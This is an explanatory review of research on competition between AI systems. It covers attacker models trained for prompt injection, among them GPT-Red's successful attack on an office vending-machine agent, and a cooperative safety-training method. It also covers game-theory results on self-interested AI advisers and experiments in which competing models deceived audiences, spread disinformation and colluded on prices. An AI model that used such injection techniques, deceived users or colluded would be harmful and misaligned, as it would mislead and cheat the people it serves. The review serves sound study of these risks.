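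OpenAI found that training an attacker against more opponents helped. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often used one narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders with different strengths, it learned to probe each one for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had suggested this remedy for Go programs.

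Most of these contests are not strictly zero-sum. The attacker is rewarded if its hidden instructions work, and the defender is rewarded only if it both resists them and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task, neither side is rewarded, so the defender has no incentive to play safe by doing nothing.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its attacks before submitting them, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender. Later versions of that attacker also beat both earlier and later defenders more often than its earlier versions did, so there was little sign of the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors.

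OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a simulated exercise left out of training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. On other held-out tests, with the strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, the model defended itself successfully from just over 50% to 89% of the time. The researchers say robustness "remains far from solved". As with KataGo, a harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

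### Training two models to cooperate

If these methods work because of rivalry, a similar method without it should do worse. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, in which two models cooperate. A conversation model drafts a reply. A feedback model decides whether the draft is unsafe or refuses needlessly, and if so suggests how to improve it. The conversation model then revises its reply.

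The conversation model gets a reward of 1 for a reply that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. Unlike a debate critic, the feedback model gains only when the reply improves, because the main part of its reward is the change in that score from the draft to the revised reply. This change is 1 when a bad draft becomes good, −1 when a good draft becomes bad, and 0 when the advice makes no difference. The feedback model receives the credit only if it also diagnosed the draft correctly.

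Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests:

| System | Harmful answers to attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Trained alone, with a separate safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models cooperating, neither trained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
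| Two models cooperating, only the feedback model trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Two models cooperating, both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The cooperating pair did best on both measures. The filter blocked harmful answers nearly as well, but it replaced whole replies with refusals, whereas the feedback model could prompt a rewrite of the risky part. Detailed feedback helped most in reducing over-refusal. When the researchers replaced it with a stock sentence based on the correct diagnosis, the model still refused 16.6% of harmless requests.

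Both of WaltzRL's models stay in use after training, so a jailbreak has to get past both. This gives it an advantage over Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, which release only the defender. A fairer comparison would use only the first drafts from WaltzRL's conversation model.

The published figures don't show which approach is better. After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4.6% of WildJailbreak attacks with WaltzRL, 6.4% with AdvGame and 21.4% with Self-RedTeam. But the three teams measured the original model at 39.0%, 58.6% and 67.5% respectively, which suggests that they judged harm differently or ran the test under different conditions.

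WaltzRL shows that a large improvement is possible without a rival that learns. It still depends on attacks, but these are fixed, with thousands of jailbreaks among its training prompts. This agrees with comparisons within the other studies, where exposure to any kind of attack brought most of the benefit and an improving attacker added to it. Researchers could also combine the two ideas by training a cooperating pair against a learning attacker, then removing the attacker and the feedback model in turn to measure what each contributes.

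All these experiments measure what an attacker can get a model to do. The harmful aim comes from the person or program writing the prompts, so the training mainly protects against misuse. A model with a harmful aim of its own could refuse every jailbreak and still pursue that aim when nobody was attacking it, and none of these tests would reveal it.

### The attacker left over from training

The process also produces a capable attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one against GPT-4.1, and it got harmful answers for at least 90% of the objectives on two benchmarks in conversations of up to five turns. It also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it hadn't been trained against. Models that had their safety training removed but weren't trained to attack succeeded only 11% to 55% of the time against GPT-4.1, so most of the attacker's skill came from practice at attacking.

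Given ten attempts at each request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and on 11.3% against the defender it had trained with. This training does not protect other developers' models, but the attacker may succeed against them.

GPT-Red's attacks can also work outside the laboratory. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a simulated exercise against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human red-teamers had.

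Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping such attackers in controlled settings for authorised testing. This is easier when the attacker is a separate model that the developer can hold back. With Self-RedTeam, anyone who downloads the defender also gets the attacker, because they are the same network. Liu and colleagues propose requiring users to accept conditions before downloading the model, and recommend adding instructions and filters that block the attacking role.

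## Misaligned AIs competing to advise one user

In debate and in attacker-defender training, developers use competition to change a model before they release it. Competition might also help after release, when several finished models with different aims try to influence the same person. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026; first appeared in 2025) prove that under certain conditions this person does almost as well as she would with an adviser who fully shared her aims, even if none of the AIs fully shares them. The theorem treats the AIs' aims as fixed and concerns which behaviour best serves those aims.

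### What a single misaligned adviser reveals

Suppose 30 of a doctor's 100 patients need a drug, but she can't tell which. Without advice, she prescribes it to nobody and is right about 70 patients. An AI adviser has information on who needs the drug, but its objective is to maximize prescriptions. It recommends the drug for the 30 patients who need it and for 30 who don't. Half of the recommended patients need it, so the doctor loses nothing by following the advice. She now prescribes the drug to 60 patients and is still right about 70, the 30 who need it and the 40 who don't get it.

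In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from each message, but the sender can still steer her by choosing what to reveal.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) calculate how much a user can gain from such an adviser. Their user guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, she gains nothing, like the doctor. If they are correlated, a message that pushes her towards "yes" on one question may also reveal something about the answer to another. Even then, the advice removes at most half of the errors she would otherwise make. In one example with six questions, she gets an average of 3.1 right on her own and 3.9 with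 the AI, below the upper limit of 4.55.

### The game between advisers

Collina and colleagues extend persuasion to several AIs and to conversations of many rounds. The game has four steps:

1. Each AI commits to a conversation rule, which determines how it replies at every point in a conversation. This represents a company releasing a model with fixed weights.
2. The user learns all the rules and decides how to question the AIs and how to act on their answers.
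3. A case comes up. The user knows some facts about it and the AIs know others.
4. The user talks to each AI privately and then acts.

Everyone's payoff depends on what the user does and on the facts of the case. An AI gains nothing from having its advice followed unless it prefers the resulting action. This differs from debate, where an AI is rewarded only for winning.

The researchers look for Nash equilibria among the AIs and compare the user's payoff in those equilibria with her payoff from an ideal adviser, a single AI that has the same information and shares her aims exactly.

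### Market alignment

The theorem requires market alignment, the condition that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of AI number i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The AIs are market-aligned with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

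|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The constant is there because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change anyone's preferences. Nobody in the game has to know the weights, which only need to exist.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies, and this version of their example uses invented numbers. Two companies each sell a drug for the same illness, and each runs an AI that advises the same doctor. A patient's health is worth 0.6 on the better drug and 0.5 on the other. Both AIs value health as much as the doctor does, but company A's AI also gains 0.1 when she prescribes drug A and loses 0.1 when she prescribes drug B. Company B's AI has the opposite bias. The average of their payoffs is exactly the patient's health, so ε is 0 even though each AI would prefer that every patient get its own company's drug.

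Suppose 60% of patients do better on drug A, and the doctor can't tell which ones. If neither AI tells her anything useful, she prescribes drug A to everyone.

| | Doctor | Maker A's AI | Maker B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI informs the doctor | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| One AI gives honest advice | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Maker A's AI prefers silence, but maker B's AI gains 0.12 by being honest, so silence isn't stable. Maker B's AI could do even better with slanted advice. If it recommended drug B to everyone who needs it and to half of the patients who would do better on drug A, it would get 0.61 and the doctor 0.57. Maker A's AI would then get only 0.53, but it could get 0.62 by giving honest advice. Any slant gives the other AI a reason to be honest, so the only stable outcomes are those in which the doctor gets the full 0.60.

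### The proof

The general argument uses the same reasoning. Let V be the user's average payoff in some equilibrium, and V* her average payoff with the ideal adviser. Suppose one AI switches to the ideal adviser's conversation rule.

1. The user now gets at least V*, because she can ignore the other AIs. Assume for now that she ends up acting the same way whichever AI made the switch.
2. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. If E is the average over cases in equilibrium and E* is the average after the switch, then E\*[Uᵢ] ≤ E[Uᵢ] for every AI.
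3. Multiplying each of these inequalities by its weight and adding them up gives E\*[Σ wᵢUᵢ] ≤ E[Σ wᵢUᵢ].
4. By market alignment, the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least V* − c − ε, and the right side is at most V − c + ε.
5. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which rearranges to V ≥ V* − 2ε.

If the user were doing worse than this, the AIs would on average gain by switching to ideal advice. At least one of them would therefore gain by switching, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

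The first step needs its assumption because the inequalities can be averaged only if they all describe the same outcome. The assumption holds when the ideal adviser could tell the user exactly which action is best, since she would take that action no matter who told her.

Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. She has to report her honest estimates in every round and then choose at random, favouring better actions. Her information and the AIs' must also overlap, so that each is less useful once she has the other. The guarantee holds in the limit of long conversations. For a choice between two actions, their formula ensures that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability only after about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

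### Choosing one adviser after a trial

In a simpler variant that avoids these complications, the user tries out all the AIs, picks the one that gives her the highest average payoff, and consults only that one. A hospital that tests several systems and then signs a contract with one supplier is in roughly this position.

The proof no longer needs a separate assumption about how the user reacts. If her payoff is below V*, any AI that switches to the ideal rule becomes her best option, and she picks it. She then hears only from that AI, so the outcome is the same whichever one switched. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and she again gets at least V* − 2ε.

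The AIs the doctor rejects still matter because they limit how far the chosen one can slant its advice. Their objectives still depend on what she does, so they have a reason to make a better offer. If maker B withdrew its AI, maker A's AI could go back to giving no useful advice, and the doctor's result would drop from 0.60 to 0.56.

### A bias that both drug makers share

Averaging the AIs' payoffs cancels opposite biases but not shared ones. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and both makers gain an extra 0.2 from any prescription. The average payoff is then health plus 0.2 when she prescribes a drug, and health alone when she doesn't. The best value of c is −0.1, which leaves the average 0.1 too high for prescriptions and 0.1 too low otherwise, so ε is 0.1. The guarantee falls from V* to V* − 0.2, a loss equal to the shared bias.

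Suppose, for example, that the AIs have no brand biases, that 40% of patients would be 0.15 better off without a drug, and that the rest benefit so much from it that an uninformed doctor treats everyone. An AI that is honest about a patient in the first group would gain 0.15 from the patient's better health but lose 0.2 from the missing prescription. Both AIs can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, and the doctor loses 0.06 on average. If those patients were 0.25 better off without the drug, either AI would gain by speaking up. In this example, competition exposes unnecessary prescriptions that do more than 0.2 of harm but can leave less harmful ones hidden.

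Ordinary commercial motives can produce a shared bias. Collina and colleagues describe the makers' biases as zero-sum because each drug has only one manufacturer, but this holds only if the doctor always prescribes something. Suppose each maker gains 0.4 when she prescribes its own drug and nothing otherwise. With two makers, the average gain from any prescription is 0.2, the same shared bias as before. With four, it is 0.1. Adding competitors therefore reduces the bias if each profits only from its own drug, but not if every maker gains equally from any prescription. Offsetting the bias in that case would take an adviser with the opposite interest, such as an insurer's AI that loses 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes.

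### Earlier results on competing persuaders

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) had already found, in *Competition in Persuasion*, that competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information they reveal. They identify a condition on the messages available to each persuader that determines whether competition always reveals at least as much as collusion would, whatever the persuaders want.

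Other results depend on the senders' aims. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that when senders have directly opposed interests, full disclosure by everyone is always an equilibrium, and that under a further technical condition it is the only possible result. Collina and colleagues point out that this condition can hold only if the user has a different best action for every possible set of facts. It therefore fails for a doctor choosing between two drugs for many kinds of patient. Market alignment does not require this, and it allows the AIs to share some aims.

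The variant in which the user picks one adviser also has a precedent. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl et al., 2020) shows that two senders are enough to give the receiver full information when the receiver can listen to only one. The result assumes that the senders are unsure of each other's aims and that each might share the receiver's. Collina and colleagues need neither assumption, but they need the AIs' biases to offset one another.

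Hearing from advisers with opposite biases is not enough if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because an uninformed judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. A defendant described as innocent is then actually innocent half the time, which is just enough for the judge to acquit.

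The judge averages 5/3, the same as for convicting everyone without hearing evidence, whereas reaching the right verdict every time would average 2. If the prosecutor took the defence lawyer's plan into account, he would gain by revealing who is guilty. The benefit therefore comes from each adviser responding to the other. Users may not get it if two companies train their models without considering what rivals' models tell users.

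*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) tested the theoretical result with people in a laboratory. Adding a second sender led the first to give less noisy information, and the receivers earned more, but the senders stopped short of the full disclosure that the theory predicts. A model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, explained the pattern.

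### Whether real preferences meet the condition

Collina and colleagues tested market alignment on three datasets. In each, they looked for the weighted combination of AI ratings that best matched a human target, then checked the match on held-out data. They tested only the market alignment condition, since the AIs did not compete or give anyone advice.

The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The target was GPT-4.1-mini, a language model prompted to score each scenario from 0 to 100 as an ordinary person with common sense would. Another model reworded that prompt to create 100 imperfect copies of the target. The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The target was the average human rating of each film, and the AIs were given 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like a typical viewer.

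With all 100 AIs, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by about 31% on ETHICS and 50% on MovieLens. The combinations gave weight to only about 18 AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the rewordings with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

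The third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as race, gender and climate. The targets were 50 individual people from each survey, and the AIs were nine existing language models. On the four surveys shown, a weighted combination of the models matched people's answers better than the best single model, and the match generally improved as more models were added.

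Part of that improvement may come from hedging. Mixing several models tends to even out their probabilities, which can lower the squared error without bringing the mixture closer to the person's views. The researchers calculated this error by comparing the probability a model gave each answer with 1 if the person chose that answer and 0 if not. On questions with four possible answers, a model that is always certain but right half the time has an average error of 1 before any scaling, while one that gives every answer 25% scores 0.75.

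None of these figures can be used directly as ε, because ε limits the error for every action and every set of facts, while an average can hide large errors in a few cases. Those may be the cases where an AI has most to gain from misleading the user. Collina and colleagues note that the proof for the pick-one game requires a close match only in the outcomes that equilibrium or the ideal adviser would produce, but their tests do not single out those outcomes.

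The tests also cast doubt on one reason to expect market alignment, which is that if every developer aims at the user's values and errs at random, the errors should cancel in a plain average. The plain average did poorly in the first two tests, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. This suggests that the AIs shared some errors, as 100 versions of one model might well do. Some of the shared error could be a general tendency to rate films too high or too low. The constant c would remove that tendency, but the fitted combinations did not include c.

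Even if errors were independent, cancelling them could take many AIs. By Collina and colleagues' formula, about 530 independently trained AIs would be enough to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability if there were 10 possible actions and 100 possible sets of facts. Far fewer companies train leading models.

### Simulated competition

The researchers simulated competition using tables of payoffs instead of language models. Two of the tables were invented and one was based on MovieLens, and each had five or six AIs. Each AI first offers the advice that suits it best, and the user picks the one adviser whose offer is best for her. The other AIs then take turns making new offers. An AI makes a new offer only if it would gain and the user would prefer that offer to her current choice.

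Three AIs from one of the invented tables show how this can unfold. There are three equally likely situations, and the user gets 0.92 from the best action in each and 0.78 from a safe fallback. Each AI has a different favourite situation, where it gets 0.95 from the user's best action. It gets 0.10 from her best action in the other two situations, and 0.70 from the fallback in all three. The first AI offers the best action in its own favourite situation and the fallback elsewhere, which gives the user 0.83 on average. The second AI can gain by matching this offer and adding the best action in its own favourite situation, which raises the user's average to 0.87. The third does the same, so the user gets the best action in every situation and averages 0.92.

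Market alignment fails badly in this example. No weighted average of the three AIs' objectives ranks the user's best action first in every case, because each AI would need more than 70% of the weight. Competition still gives her the ideal result, so market alignment is sufficient for that result but not necessary.

In the simulations, the user never got less than the theorem guarantees. She usually did better, but in a few cases she got exactly the guaranteed amount, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Adding a second AI often brought a large gain. The ICML 2026 version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds in its abstract that competition did not always help when market alignment failed.

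### What the user has to know

The theorem assumes that the user knows each AI's conversation rule and can work out how well it would serve her. In practice she has to learn this from experience. Suppose the results of her decisions vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one AI is better than another by 0.02 on average. She would need to try each AI on about 1,800 cases, and find out how each case turned out, before the difference was twice its standard error.

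If the user notices only differences larger than some threshold t, an AI that improves its advice by less than t may not win her over. In the pick-one game, the same proof then guarantees roughly V* minus the larger of 2ε and t. For example, if t is 0.1, she can lose up to about 0.1 even if the AIs' biases cancel perfectly.

Her judgement might also be biased. If she prefers the AI that agrees with her, as Sharma and colleagues found people sometimes do, the AIs will compete to please her. That helps her only to the extent that the advice she likes is also good for her. An AI could also behave well during the trial and differently afterwards. The model excludes this by assuming that each AI commits to a rule, but Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will become less realistic as AI systems change more over time. They also acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute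 even in simpler games, so real companies may never reach one.

### Joint changes and shared aims

In a Nash equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its rule alone, but two AIs might gain by changing together. With a single user, market alignment also limits the harm from such agreements. If ε is 0, the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs moves exactly with the user's, so an agreement that harms her must also harm at least one AI with positive weight. With a larger ε, an agreement that benefits all those AIs can lower her payoff by up to 2ε. In the drug example, the makers could profitably agree to hide unnecessary prescriptions but not to hide which drug works better. This limit applies only to payoffs inside the model, so AIs that can reward each other in some other way may still collude.

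The guarantee therefore depends mainly on how different the AIs' biases are, and Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit this in a real market. The biases may be similar, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Many companies also benefit if people use AI more, so their models might all be slow to tell a user that she doesn't need AI. Adding a competitor with the same motive would not reduce that bias.

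### Several users with different aims

A real AI serves many people who want different things. Four of the five researchers study this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). They find that whether competition protects every user depends on whether an AI can treat users differently. If it can, the AIs in effect compete separately for each user, and a version of market alignment guarantees each user a good result. If every user faces the same conversation rule, as with a model anyone can download, the guarantee can fail completely.

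Their example has two users and two AIs. Each user has to pick one of many answers or give up. Suppose there are 20 answers, the right one is worth 0.9 and giving up is worth 0.05. A blind guess is worth 0.045 on average, so uninformed users give up. The first AI gets 1/3 if the first user finds the right answer and 2/3 if the second user gives up. The second AI has the same preferences with the users swapped. If neither AI reveals the answer, both users give up and each AI gets 2/3. If either AI reveals the answer to everyone, both users get it right and each AI gets 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, in which each user gets 0.05 instead of 0.9.

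With personalisation, the first AI gains by telling only the first user, and the second AI gains by telling only the second. Both users get 0.9, but each AI gets 1/3, less than the 2/3 it would get if both stayed silent. The AIs therefore have a reason to collude even though the market-alignment condition holds exactly. The protection against joint changes that exists with one user does not extend to two.

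The follow-up also allows the AIs to have different information. The theorem then compares the user's result with what she would get from an ideal adviser who has only the information that all the relevant AIs share. If only one company's AI can recognise a rare side effect, the theorem does not guarantee that the user will hear about it.

Collina and colleagues ran a test on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the AIs. They found that combinations of models matched most groups' preferences well, though some groups were harder to match. They also tested a stricter condition that helps when everyone faces the same rule, which requires each relevant AI's aims to be a weighted combination of the users' aims. The errors were about 40% larger under this condition.

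These guarantees cover only the people who use the AIs. If a user wants to write malware, her ideal adviser helps her do it well, and competition may push the AIs towards doing so. If all the AIs are reluctant to help, that reluctance could survive competition, just as the drug makers' shared interest in prescriptions did. But if one AI prefers to help, she can choose that one.

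## How language models behave when they compete for customers and audiences

Collina and colleagues assume that the user can work out how well each AI's advice would serve her. Real customers and voters often have to choose between two messages that they cannot check, so a false claim may win them over as easily as a better product. Since 2025, several research groups have made language models compete for simulated customers, voters and contracts, and counted how often the models misled someone. Misconduct was common in some of these experiments and increased in others, but it is harder to tell whether competition caused it.

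### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks. In the first, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a sales pitch. In the second, it read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a short campaign speech. In the third, it turned a news article into a social media post meant to get as many likes as possible. El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to its source in all three tasks. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

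The model in training wrote two messages for each source. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters did not see the source, so they could not check the messages against it.

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the two messages. If most characters chose a phone case because the pitch made it sound durable, the model learns from that reason as well as the choice.

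El and Zou measured success by having the audience choose between messages from the trained model and the untrained one. They used GPT-4o to check each message for misconduct, which in sales pitches meant anything that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. In speeches and posts, any number or quantitative claim missing from the source counted as "disinformation". GPT-4o also checked the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

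### Small increases from low starting rates

The paper's abstract reports that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, that vote share rose by 4.9% while disinformation rose by 22.3%, and that engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. These comparisons mix two scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The misconduct figures are relative increases, often from a low starting rate. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand.

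Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. For sales, the gain comes from a model trained with rejection fine-tuning, and the rise in deception from one trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain is Llama's and the disinformation is Qwen's. The table below shows each model's gain alongside its own misconduct, using text feedback throughout.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training |
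|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive marketing | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

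The clearest increase was in Qwen's posts. GPT-4o flagged about 17 of the 1,024 before training and about 49 after. One post said a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with unsupported numbers fell.

The sales result is much weaker. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training. The whole increase came from the other run, where the share rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. Before training, populist language was already far more common than any other kind of misconduct, appearing in 26.7% of Qwen's speeches. That rose to 29.9% after text feedback.

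El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so a model can learn from a simulated audience how to persuade real customers. Deception probably contributed little to this success, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if all of those had been certain to win, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to an even split, compared with the 5.9 points the model gained with the simulated audience. Unless GPT-4o missed much of the deception, most of the gain must have come from changes it did not flag. A company might therefore be able to filter out the deceptive pitches and keep most of the extra sales.

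### Whether the rival mattered

El and Zou interpret the results as a trade-off in which models become more competitive but less aligned, and they warn of a race to the bottom. But during training, the only rival was another draft by the same model. A company with no competitors could collect the same data by showing a focus group two versions of an advertisement. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers train a model on an audience's approval. Shapira and colleagues found much the same when they selected answers that a reward model preferred. Competition may give companies a stronger motive to train their models this way, but the experiment didn't test that.

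The experiments also lacked a control in which the model had no rival. Researchers could add one by having the audience rate messages one at a time and training the model on those ratings. They could also train a model on randomly chosen drafts of its own, to check whether further training on its own writing makes it less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers.

Results from a second audience suggest that the audience's tastes matter. El and Zou repeated the training with characters defined only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains were about as large as before, or larger. Populism again rose, by an average of 19.3%, as did deceptive marketing, by an average of 18.0%. But disinformation in the speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell by 5.7%. Since the contest had the same form both times, competition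 alone does not determine how much misconduct a model learns.

El and Zou tested each trained model on new examples of the task it had practised, so their results don't show whether it had acquired a general aim of deceiving people. A model that adds a number to a post may have learned only a style in which numbers are common. Testing whether it had become less honest in general would require unrelated tasks with no audience to win over.

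In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran another experiment, in which four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic debated the same tasks over several rounds, with and without a contest. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models in the prompt that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that a loser would be removed from the platform.

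The competitive prompt made the models less accurate. The researchers scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 1 by checking its claims against web pages. The average score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 for short persuasive essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 for research proposals. A combined score for boasting, aggression, inflammatory language and flattery more than quadrupled on both tasks. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 20% on difficult search questions, which had definite answers and so left the models less room for empty rhetoric.

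Because nobody trained the models between the two versions, the prompt must have caused the difference. But the prompt added a threat as well as competition, and it may have led the models to act out a dramatic role. Testing a prompt that threatened to remove a model for poor work, without mentioning a rival, would show how much the threat contributed.

### A year of emails between rival businesses

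Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied much longer competition between models with no special training. They analysed Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the company Andon Labs in which models, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each model starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, buys stock and sets its own prices. The models share customers, and each is scored on its own profit. They can send one another money, goods and private emails. Their instructions are to run a profitable business and do not mention deception or collusion.

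The researchers examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent to one another over 20 simulated years. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, whether or not the sender acted on it. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to align prices at about $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the emails without showing it which models had sent them. It also extracted factual claims, which a program checked against the simulation's records.

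By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. They turned up in all 20 simulations and came from 59 of the 79 businesses. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion. The overall rate depends on who judges the emails and what counts:

| Method of counting | Misaligned emails |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 11.5% |
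| GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | 10.4% |
| Only emails that all three judges flagged | 7.4% |
| Emails that any of the three judges flagged | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, false factual claims excluded | 4.4% |

The judges may have missed some cases. When one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, all three judges recognised only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned.

Most of the false claims could have been mistakes. About 85% of them concerned past actions, usually payments and sometimes deliveries of goods. The agents had a tool that listed recent transactions, and in 73% of the false payment claims the sender had used it within the previous simulated day. Yet checking did not seem to help, since 44% of claims that followed a relevant check were false, compared with 29% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may check more often in complicated situations,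 where mistakes are also more likely.

The researchers also looked for signs of intent in summaries of the models' private reasoning. They had summaries for 218 misaligned emails, of which only 33 (15%) confirmed a misaligned intent. All 33 were among the 87 emails with other kinds of misconduct, mostly collusion, and none were among the 131 with false factual claims. Treating those 131 false claims as honest errors lowers the overall rate of misalignment from 12.6% to 7.5%.

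A summary can leave out a motive, so these figures are minimums. The researchers also found 69 emails that had seemed innocent until the senders' reasoning showed they knew they were misleading the recipient. Some misconduct was clearly deliberate, but the 12.6% figure does not measure how often the models chose to lie.

The strongest predictor of a misaligned email was how the recipient had recently behaved. The odds were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from that recipient had been misaligned. For a sender that otherwise wrote misaligned emails 10% of the time, the rate would be about 15.5%. The odds ratio fell to 1.42 when the researchers compared each sender with its own usual behaviour. Part of the link may arise because a price-fixing offer and the email accepting it can both count as misconduct. The researchers observed the models without intervening, so the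 study cannot show that one bad email caused the next.

Low stock also predicted misconduct, with an odds ratio of 1.58, but this result was less certain with the other two judges. The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days, although the researchers had expected the models to become steadily worse as the competition went on.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how capable a model was and how often it engaged in misconduct. They ranked 12 of the models on capability by how much profit each made when running the business alone. Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. Misconduct rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and misconduct.

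The study compared the solo and competitive runs on business results and not on honesty, so the solo runs do not serve as a control for misconduct. The same 12 models made an average profit of $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 alone. Sharing customers would probably reduce each seller's profit, and customers may have benefited from lower prices. A solo agent also has no competitors to email, so it cannot lie to them or propose a cartel. The study therefore shows that misconduct occurs in a competitive market, but not that competition caused it. Agents write to suppliers in both settings, so counting the false claims in those emails would be a fairer comparison.

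### Buyers who accept the first offer

Competition can reward good products only if buyers compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market from Microsoft, where language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's assistant searches for restaurants or building contractors, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses.

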